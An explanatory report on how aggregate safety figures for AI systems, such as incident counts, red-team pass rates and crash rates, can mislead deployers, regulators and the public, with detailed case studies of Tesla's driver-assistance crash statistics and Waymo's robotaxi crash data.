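# How aggregate safety reports shape beliefs about AI risk among deployers, regulators and the public

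## What a summary figure can and cannot say about risk

An aggregate safety report is a published summary that reduces many tests, uses or incidents to a few figures or a verdict. Examples include a crash rate for a fleet of automated cars, an accuracy score for software that reads X-rays, a yearly count of AI incidents, and a developer's statement that its newest model poses a "very low" risk of catastrophe. These summaries matter because hardly anyone outside the company that builds or runs a system can inspect its raw failure data, and few readers would have the time or training to do so.

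Deployers, regulators and the public all act on aggregate safety reports. Deployers are organisations, such as hospitals or transport companies, that use an AI system made by someone else. They decide whether to buy it and how closely their staff should watch it. Regulators decide whether to permit the system, restrict it or order a recall. Members of the public decide whether to ride in a self-driving car or follow a chatbot's advice, and as voters they also influence regulators. Mistakes in either direction cause harm. A hospital that overestimates a tool's safety may install one that misses disease, while people who refuse a self-driving car that crashes less often than they do will have more crashes.

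### From event to belief

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, or an AI diagnostic program misses a tumour. Someone has to notice the event, judge that it counts as an incident (an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in some databases, nearly did) and record it. A publisher then summarises the records, choosing a period, a definition and often a comparison. Readers use the summary, or a news story about it, to judge how dangerous the system is.

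Reporting error is the difference between the risk a report states or implies and the best independent estimate of that risk. Belief error is the difference between the risk a reader believes in and the same estimate. A report with little reporting error can still leave a reader with a large belief error if the reader misunderstands the figure. A reader who distrusts a company may also discount its inflated safety claim and form a roughly accurate belief.

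Hospital care offers a rare measurement of how many harm events go unrecorded or unreported before anyone compiles a summary. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had identified cases of harm among patients discharged in October 2018, and later asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured them. The answers covered 266 harm events, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had missed 49% of them, and for another 16% the inspectors could not tell. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions, because staff often did not consider the event to be harm. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, the hospitals had captured 94 events. Federal or state rules required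 them to report 15 of those to outside authorities, and they reported 5, so an official who relied on these required reports would have known of 5 of the 266 events.

A summary's meaning can also change on its way to the reader. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an informal blog post by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from the press. The post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian, a British newspaper, ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale that ended with "study finds", although there was no study.

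### Counts, rates and reporting

The number of incidents in a record is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability

The number of recorded incidents equals exposure times the incident rate times the reporting probability. Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could have happened, such as miles driven, patients seen or conversations held. The incident rate is the number of real incidents divided by exposure, and the reporting probability is the share of real incidents that are recorded. This equation is true by definition, but it is easy to forget when a report gives only the number of recorded incidents.

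Take an invented AI service over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Incident rate (per million uses) | 10 | 6 | × 0.6 |
| Real incidents | 100 | 180 | × 1.8 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 18 | × 3.6 |

A newspaper could truthfully write that recorded incidents had more than tripled, from 5 to 18. But that increase measures neither the change in risk per use, which fell by 40%, nor the change in real incidents, which rose by 80%. A deployer deciding whether to adopt the service needs the first of these figures, and a regulator who answers for the total amount of harm should also care about the second. If the reporting probability had dropped to 2%, the record for the second year would have held about four incidents, fewer than the year before, although the real number had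 grown. A reader who knows only the recorded counts cannot tell how much of the change came from the amount of use, the risk per use or the reporting probability.

Something close to this seems to have happened with chatbots. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimate that, over the same period, the number of such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by about 45%, while total harm grew by two thirds. These numbers are rough because they extrapolate from one company's data to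 the whole market. After allowing for the uncertainty, the researchers put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at 59%, and the probability that both rose at 10%. The remaining 31% or so was too unclear to classify.

Reporting probability is a particular concern because it changes over time and almost nobody measures it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI systems, describes two opposite pressures: public attention to AI brings more incidents into the press, while growing familiarity makes each one less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting probably dominates. Hospitals again show how large the shift can be. According to TechTarget, HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, so they captured about 14%. The later review puts the captured share between 35% and 51%, depending on how unclear cases are counted.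 Even with no change in actual harm, a shift of that size would raise recorded harm to between 2.5 and 3.6 times its old level.

Shojania (2008), in *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems*, complained that hospital incident systems produce "numerators without denominators", or counts of incidents with no measure of exposure. If exposure held steady, the counts could still show a trend, but these systems catch so few events that a small change in reporting habits hides any real trend. Yearly counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, and exposure to AI has changed over time.

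A rate is usually more informative than a count, but it depends on what its publisher counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures in use by multiplying a model's measured failure probability by the expected number of queries, then repeats the calculation under stricter and looser definitions of failure. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%, so the comparison between them changes depending on whether gibberish counts as a safety failure. Rates also tend to treat mild and grave failures alike. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-fail rates and just 36 distinguished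 levels of severity.

### When a test finds no failures

Zero failures is a very persuasive result in a safety report, and the rule of three shows how much it establishes about the true failure rate. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. At any higher failure rate, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate when every test passes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

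A thousand tests with zero failures do not by themselves rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. That figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the true number may be far lower.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. A result of no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, is consistent with a rate as high as 0.57%, and none in 2,100 with a rate as high as 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand prompts would give none in the 520-prompt test 59% of the time. For a model that does so once in a hundred prompts, the chance is only 0.5%. Clean results are therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur argues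 that both conclusions deserve attention, since critics sometimes dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

The arithmetic assumes independent tests, but test sets often consist of many variations on a few templates. If 1,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the standard correction makes them equivalent to roughly 290 independent tests. The number of possible failures would then rise from 30,000 to about 100,000. Kaur treats substituting 290 for 1,000 as an approximation, but clustering always weakens the evidence from a clean result.

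The tests must also resemble real use, which is a harder condition to meet. Without some reason to think they do, even a large number of clean tests sets no upper limit on failures after release, because the model might fail on the kind of request the testers left out. Kaur compared two standard test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the tests may be closer to what real attackers type. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each test result by how often the request occurs in practice. In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones. After weighting by how often users make each kind of request, they estimate that unrefused hateful requests are about seven times as frequent as unrefused self-harm requests.

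*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* sets out two questions that medical reviewers ask about any claim that no harm occurred: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the researchers study, for how long? AI developers often don't give enough information to answer the second question. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

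### Baselines, averages and the "actual" risk

A crash rate means little without a baseline to compare it with, and the baseline can mislead as badly as the rate itself. Both figures have to count the same kind of event under similar conditions, but in the United States they often don't. The Standing General Order, a federal order in force since 2021, makes companies report certain crashes involving automated driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that these include crashes far too minor for a police report, whereas the national data on human drivers come from police reports. From a survey completed in 2010, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated that drivers don't report about 30% of crashes to police, which means about 43 unreported crashes for every 100 in police files. Comparing all of a company's crashes with police-reported human ones therefore makes automation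 look too dangerous. Comparing automated driving on easy roads with human driving on all roads makes it look too safe, so Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, want geography, road type and operating conditions matched before anyone draws a conclusion. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for Tesla's driver-assistance crash statistics.

An average can be correct and still hide a group for whom the system is dangerous. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. It was right 87% of the time, and accuracy ranged from 83% to 91% when the results were broken down by sex, age and race. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups without patient labels, using the model's predictions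 and image features from a separate, non-medical AI model. In one group accuracy was only 61%, because the model called nearly every heart enlarged and correctly identified just 2% of the normal ones. The overall accuracy also hides how often the model missed enlarged hearts, since it found only 47% of them. Judging by the published numbers, about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "normal" would have scored around 85%. Even a test with no failures is weaker evidence about a small group than about the whole population. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups. Under this rule, when a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate (at 95% confidence) is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If 50 of 1,000 flawless tests were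 in Welsh, the limit for Welsh speakers would be 6%, twenty times the overall limit.

Nobody can observe the actual risk, so reporting error and belief error both measure distance from the best independent estimate. Every such estimate has gaps in detection and relies on assumptions about exposure. Perhaps the best case is California, where companies testing autonomous cars must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues treat these records as the nearest thing to ground truth. When they divided incidents from the AI Incident Database by that mileage, the rate fell even though the count was flat, but with so few incidents the decline could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.274). Lin and colleagues observe that the people with the fullest data are often the operators, who have an interest in the answer. Sometimes it is better to give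 no estimate, and Mengesha and colleagues would abstain where experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred.

Researchers and regulators have four main ways of estimating the risk of an AI system in use:

- Mandatory records: the law obliges companies to report every event of a defined kind. This raises reporting probability, but events outside the definition stay invisible, and without exposure data the result is still only a count.
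- Matched comparison: analysts set the system beside human drivers, doctors or another baseline under conditions as similar as they can make them.
- External validation: people independent of the maker test the system's stated performance on their own data, for instance a hospital's own patients.
- Expert review: specialists examine the evidence and give a judgement. For catastrophes that have never happened there may be little else to go on, and the judgement depends heavily on who the specialists are and what the developer lets them see.

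## Tesla's crash statistics for its driver assistance

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot, which dates from 2015, steers, brakes and accelerates, and for years drivers used it almost entirely on freeways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Both are Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when necessary.

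Since the third quarter of 2018, Tesla has published figures for the average distance its cars travel between crashes. According to *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024), Tesla first split the figures into three categories: driving with Autopilot, driving without it but with "active safety features" such as automatic emergency braking, and driving with neither. In 2021 it moved to two categories, with and without Autopilot. In November 2025 Tesla published a report on Full Self-Driving (FSD) alone.

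Most people see Tesla's crash statistics as a comparison with a US average. According to EVMagz, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology for the third quarter of 2025, about nine times the US average of 702,000 miles per crash. Electrek reported that Tesla's FSD page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles, about eight times the 660,000 miles listed for the average US driver.

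### From miles between crashes to "10x safer"

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, first said in July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer, and told investors that this would drive sales. The chair of the board, Robyn Denholm, repeated the figure that November, at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for the chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk showed a chart that read "85% less crashes", equivalent to travelling seven times as far between crashes, and said that Tesla would probably let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two, but it had still not done so six months later. These details come from a May 2026 Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management republished.

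The executives' claim differs from the statistic, which compares people driving with FSD to people driving without it. The people using FSD are supposed to catch its mistakes. Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of evidence the company prepared for approval in the European Union, attributes the low collision rate to the whole arrangement, including driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over. That rate doesn't measure how often the car would crash by itself.

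Tesla also publishes a less flattering comparison, between FSD and Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) listed about 2.2 million miles per major collision for the manually driven cars, which makes FSD's advantage over them about 2.4-fold rather than eightfold. Tesla's executives chose the eightfold comparison, although the company's notes on its method call the one within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid".

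### Unlike crashes and unlike cars

Tesla counts a crash as a major collision if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. The US average it uses for comparison counts vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to trigger an airbag, so the US average includes crashes that Tesla's figure leaves out.

Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for the Reuters investigation, comparing airbag crashes with airbag crashes. The advantage Tesla claimed for cars using its driver assistance fell from about tenfold to about threefold. Two other researchers checked the work. Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer than the average driver, because the other problems with the comparison remained.

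Tesla considered three federal sources and chose the tow-away sample as the closest match in severity. It found one of the others too broad, since about 72% of the crashes in it damaged only property, and the other too narrow, since it covers only deaths. That is a reasonable argument for using the database, but the database also records airbag deployments, which Tesla could have used. Tesla adds that some errors may bias the comparison against it, since people don't report every crash to the police, though underreporting is probably less common for crashes that need a tow truck.

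Tesla estimated some of the "US averages" on the page using data from its own cars. Federal data contain no highway figures comparable with Tesla's, so the company applied the pattern in its own manually driven fleet to the national rate. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions by multiplying the rate for major ones by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own cars. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore contains the same tow-away error as the claim about major ones and can't independently support it.

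Teslas on US roads are also newer than average, at 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Newer cars of most makes have automatic braking and blind-spot warnings. In Tesla's European evidence, manually driven Teslas in North America with active safety features had 0.51 major collisions per million miles from January to October 2025. Those without them, mostly early models, had 1.18, or 2.3 times as many. Differences in drivers may explain some of that gap, but comparing FSD with the national fleet still credits FSD with protection that a buyer could get from almost any new car.

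Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that the shorter window leaves out some crashes to which FSD contributed, because a driver facing an unexpected danger can take much longer than five seconds to respond. But the longer window would attribute to FSD some crashes that drivers caused well after taking control. Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret, so outsiders cannot count how many crashes fall between the two limits.

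Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also objects that a violent enough crash destroys the equipment Tesla's cars use to report crashes automatically. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Such gaps have little effect on the headline ratio, because Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD in North America in the first ten months of 2025, and ten missing ones would have added less than 3%. They would have a much larger effect on a count of deaths, which Tesla's report does not list separately.

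### Highway miles

Differences in road type can make driver assistance look much safer than unassisted driving even when it isn't. Suppose a car crashes 0.2 times per million miles on highways and once per million miles in cities, whether or not the driver uses the system. Drivers use the system mostly on highways.

| | Highway share of miles | Highway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Overall crashes per million miles |
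|---|---|---|---|---|
| With assistance | 90% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Without assistance | 40% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

The first overall rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, and the second is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.68. Driving with assistance therefore looks about 2.4 times safer, although the system in this invented example prevents no crashes.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tested how far road type explained Autopilot's crash record from mid-2018 to early 2021. Tesla's reports did not break mileage down by road type, so Goodall took that breakdown from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Their drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, but only 30% of their manual miles. He used a national study that had recorded 3,500 people in their own cars to calculate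 that crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. He then recalculated each Tesla crash rate as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, as in the national study.

The adjustment raised the Autopilot crash rates by about 62% and the manual ones by about 1%. Before the adjustment, Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than manual driving with active safety features. Afterwards it had 10% fewer, and in two of the eleven quarters it had more.

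Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, about 13% were under 40, compared with 38% of licensed US drivers, and the youngest drivers crash far more often than others. Adjusting the data to match the ages of US drivers raised Tesla drivers' crash rates by about 11%. The correction applies to both Autopilot and manual driving, so it mainly affects comparisons with the rest of the country.

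The 10% figure is rough because it relies on data from a few cars, many of them around Boston, and assumes that moving off the freeway raises Autopilot's crash rate as much as it raises ordinary drivers'. But the gap between 93% and 30% is so wide that any plausible correction would remove much of the original advantage.

The gap is narrower for FSD. In Tesla's European evidence, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on highways, against 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Dividing total collisions by total miles makes FSD look 2.5 times safer than those cars. If both groups had driven the manual group's mix of roads, the ratio would have been 1.9. FSD also had fewer major collisions on all four types of road, from 40% fewer on local streets to 69% fewer on main through roads.

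This is much better evidence than "10x safer", and critics acknowledge some of the improvements. Koopman calls separating highway from other driving a good start, and approves of Tesla's practice of counting crashes regardless of fault. Since November 2025 Tesla has also excluded Autopilot's easy highway miles from the FSD figures. Its fleet allows a comparison between similar cars using one definition of a crash, which Goodall considered promising even in the older reports.

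Tesla describes its results as associations, not causal estimates, so the remaining ratio of 1.9 may not measure the effect of FSD. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and research cited by Reuters shows that they often avoid such systems in complicated traffic. The FSD cars may also be newer, because Tesla limits that group to cars with its Hardware 4 computer, while its definition of the manual group has no such limit. For these differences to account for the whole gap, FSD would have to be used on miles that are about half as dangerous as the manual miles on the same type of road. That is a large difference, but not an absurd one if people take over whenever driving gets difficult. Koopman thinks a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

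In tests in eight European countries, engineers drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a true rate as high as one such collision per 264,000 miles. At the North American crash rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, a car would have about a two-in-three chance of driving that far without a major collision.

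### The revision of January 2023

In early January 2023, Tesla replaced its past quarterly figures. It said the old ones included crashes in which no restraint had deployed, crashes counted more than once, and invalid or duplicate mileage records. The effect on Autopilot's reported crash rate was modest. Goodall compared archived copies of the page and found that individual quarters changed by between −11% and +13%, and the average crash rate fell by 3.6%.

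Tesla merged its two old categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, into one. The merged rate should lie between the two old rates, and close to the rate with active safety features, because automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive. Instead, it followed the rate without those features, and in eight of eleven quarters it was higher than both old rates. A weighted average of two numbers cannot exceed both, so Tesla must also have changed the underlying crash or mileage figures.

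For the first quarter of 2020, one period where the numbers allow it, Goodall calculated that Teslas would have had to travel 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them, which he thought highly unlikely. Tesla's later data support his view. In 2025, cars without the features accounted for less than 1% of manual mileage, although the share was surely higher in 2020 and the categories may not match exactly.

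The revision made Autopilot look better. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving with active safety features, a ratio of 2.0. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without, a ratio of 4.7. Goodall considered several innocent explanations, such as an unusual definition of "active safety features", as well as the possibility that Tesla had left some data out. He could not determine the cause without information that only Tesla has.

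### What the Standing General Order can check

The Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report known severe crashes involving Level 2 systems and all known crashes of more highly automated vehicles, such as robotaxis. It does not require them to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA can't use the order to calculate a crash rate or check the one Tesla publishes. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. The crash data also exclude near misses, traffic violations and cars that stop in front of fire engines.

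NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies. The order does serve that purpose, but no other federal body has taken on checking the rankings. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment and has brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

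Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 about the tow-away comparison, the age of the fleet, the five-second window and the lost telemetry (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They urged the agency to collect mileage, fleet size, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's figures or requested the data behind them, and asked for a reply by 6 July. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it (Kirkham, 2026). No fuller answer appears to be public.

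Tesla has also withheld information from the public about its robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with human safety monitors. NHTSA asked about the service within weeks. Tesla requested confidentiality for its answers, and there was no public version of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Until May 2026 Tesla also redacted the descriptions of what happened in its robotaxi crash reports, so outsiders could count the crashes but not tell who had hit whom.

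Fortune (2026) had only a count of 14 robotaxi crashes, so it divided an estimated 800,000 miles by that count to get one crash per 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers, which made the robotaxis seem to crash four times as often as people. Fourteen is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Different definitions might explain it, because Tesla's European evidence counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, whereas robotaxi companies must report much lighter contacts. Fortune's comparison therefore had the same kind of fault as Tesla's comparison of airbag and tow-away crashes, but it made the cars look more dangerous.

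A bare count also combines crashes in which a robotaxi hit another car with those in which another car hit the robotaxi. Goodall found in earlier work, summarised in his 2023 paper, that other vehicles struck automated cars from behind five times as often as they struck human-driven ones, largely because companies tested so much in cities. The narratives released in May 2026 partly helped Tesla on the question of fault, so by redacting them for so long the company had withheld evidence in its own favour. In their letter a month later, the senators still complained that Tesla redacted the details of FSD crashes, but their source was Koopman's post of November 2025, from before the release.

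### Whether the figures misled anyone

Tesla's own description of its method and a recalculation that other specialists checked are strong evidence that the company's comparison with the US average has a large reporting error. There is much less evidence about belief error, and most of it comes from European regulators' correspondence, which Reuters obtained through public records requests.

Kirkham and Mannes report in *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* that Tesla sent its safety report to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, in November 2024, with a letter claiming that more use of FSD makes roads safer. RDW approved FSD in April 2026, and Tesla promptly sent Swedish regulators slides with the sevenfold claim and an estimate that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. That estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the United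 States, including lorries and motorcycles.

Neither regulator says it relied on these numbers. RDW said it does its own tests and does not decide on the basis of "marketing claims or external statistics", and the Swedish agency said it looks "beyond headline figures". Regulators would probably say this in any case, but the long Dutch review makes RDW's statement believable. RDW had spent more than a year on the application, and Tesla says that it and RDW spent several months auditing the collision data in Tesla's European evidence, checking for duplicates and for crashes recorded under the wrong driving mode. Such an audit can establish that the counts are right, but not that the drivers and conditions being compared are alike. A Greek regulator, explaining why the country intended to approve FSD, cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents.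 The Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

The clearest evidence that the statistics influenced anyone's beliefs comes from Norway, where several Tesla drivers cited the safety report in letters urging the road authority to allow FSD. One wrote that the technology could cut accidents by "up to 90%", which is Tesla's tenfold claim expressed as a percentage. If the writer believed this, the belief was wrong by a large margin, the same margin as Tesla's figure. But these drivers were already enthusiasts, and they may have used the number to support a view they already held. Stein-Helge Mundal, the official who answered them, was unpersuaded and replied that Tesla's figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics.

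The senators worry that inflated figures encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. Some drivers do over-rely on Tesla's systems. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that NBC News identified 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. But nothing connects those drivers to the safety reports. Months of uneventful trips or the name "Full Self-Driving" could have made them just as confident.

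## Waymo's crash data, an independent check and public distrust

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars carry passengers without a driver on board to catch their mistakes, although remote staff sometimes advise them. Waymo publishes much of the safety data that Tesla keeps secret, and outside researchers have checked its record. If openness about safety data were enough to make public beliefs match the evidence, beliefs about Waymo should match it.

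### What Waymo publishes

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The page also links each crash to its entry in the federal records, so anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

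Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The estimate uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page.

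| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. The three serious ones seem to be those Slotkin describes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, none of which was the Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, a driver going about 98 mph set off a seven-car crash that killed someone in another vehicle and damaged an empty Waymo. A driver fleeing the police hit a Waymo and then two pedestrians. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then killed the rider.

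This comparison avoids the main faults of Tesla's by matching robotaxis with human-driven cars on the same type of crash, those with an airbag deployment, and on streets in the same city. The age of the cars also matters less. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the robotaxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

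### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with the crash reports that all operators of highly automated cars had filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two firms sometimes report the same crash. The researchers removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They also removed two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

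The three researchers then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any crash where no two agreed. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the counted crashes, 64 of them with no human driver.

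Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
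|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because Waymo had only two crashes there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The San Francisco estimate of 35% fewer crashes is more reliable, but it is based on only 25 crashes, and the uncertainty range runs from roughly 4% to 58% fewer.

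The mix of cities had almost no effect on the overall figure, unlike the mix of road types, which distorted the figure for Tesla's Autopilot. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers in the study drove more in Phoenix and Los Angeles than anywhere else. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

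The judgement about which crashes to count matters much more. Waymo's driverless cars appear in 372 of the 736 reports. Counting all of them would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the definite "yes" cases would give a rate 88% below it. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of its crashes were reportable, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of them.

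Some evidence suggests that Teoh and colleagues did not make errors on that scale. The federal records mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of those they rejected. They take this as a sign that their method was conservative, but their numbers don't quite support that. The rejected group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. Across all three groups, police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, a count based on police involvement would include about 83 of their crashes. Waymo's rate would then be 59% lower than that of human drivers instead of 68% lower.

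The study is an independent analysis of data that mostly came from Waymo. The company supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, nearly all of which were partly redacted. Two of the three IIHS researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist of good practice for such studies. However, Waymo would violate a federal order if it failed to report a crash, and an injured person, the police or an insurer could expose the omission. A greater limitation is that the study ends in 2024, and Waymo has driven about four-fifths of its driverless miles since then.

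### Crashes that people don't report

Many human drivers don't report their crashes, which makes them look safer than they are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, partly because drivers fear higher insurance premiums. Both shares are higher than the 30% in NHTSA's older survey.

Researchers can correct for underreporting by adding an estimate of the missing human crashes or by removing robotaxi crashes too minor to report. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the data and raises the human figures to match. Without that adjustment, its injury crash rate would be about 74% below the human rate, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for airbag crashes or serious injuries, for which it has no good estimate of underreporting.

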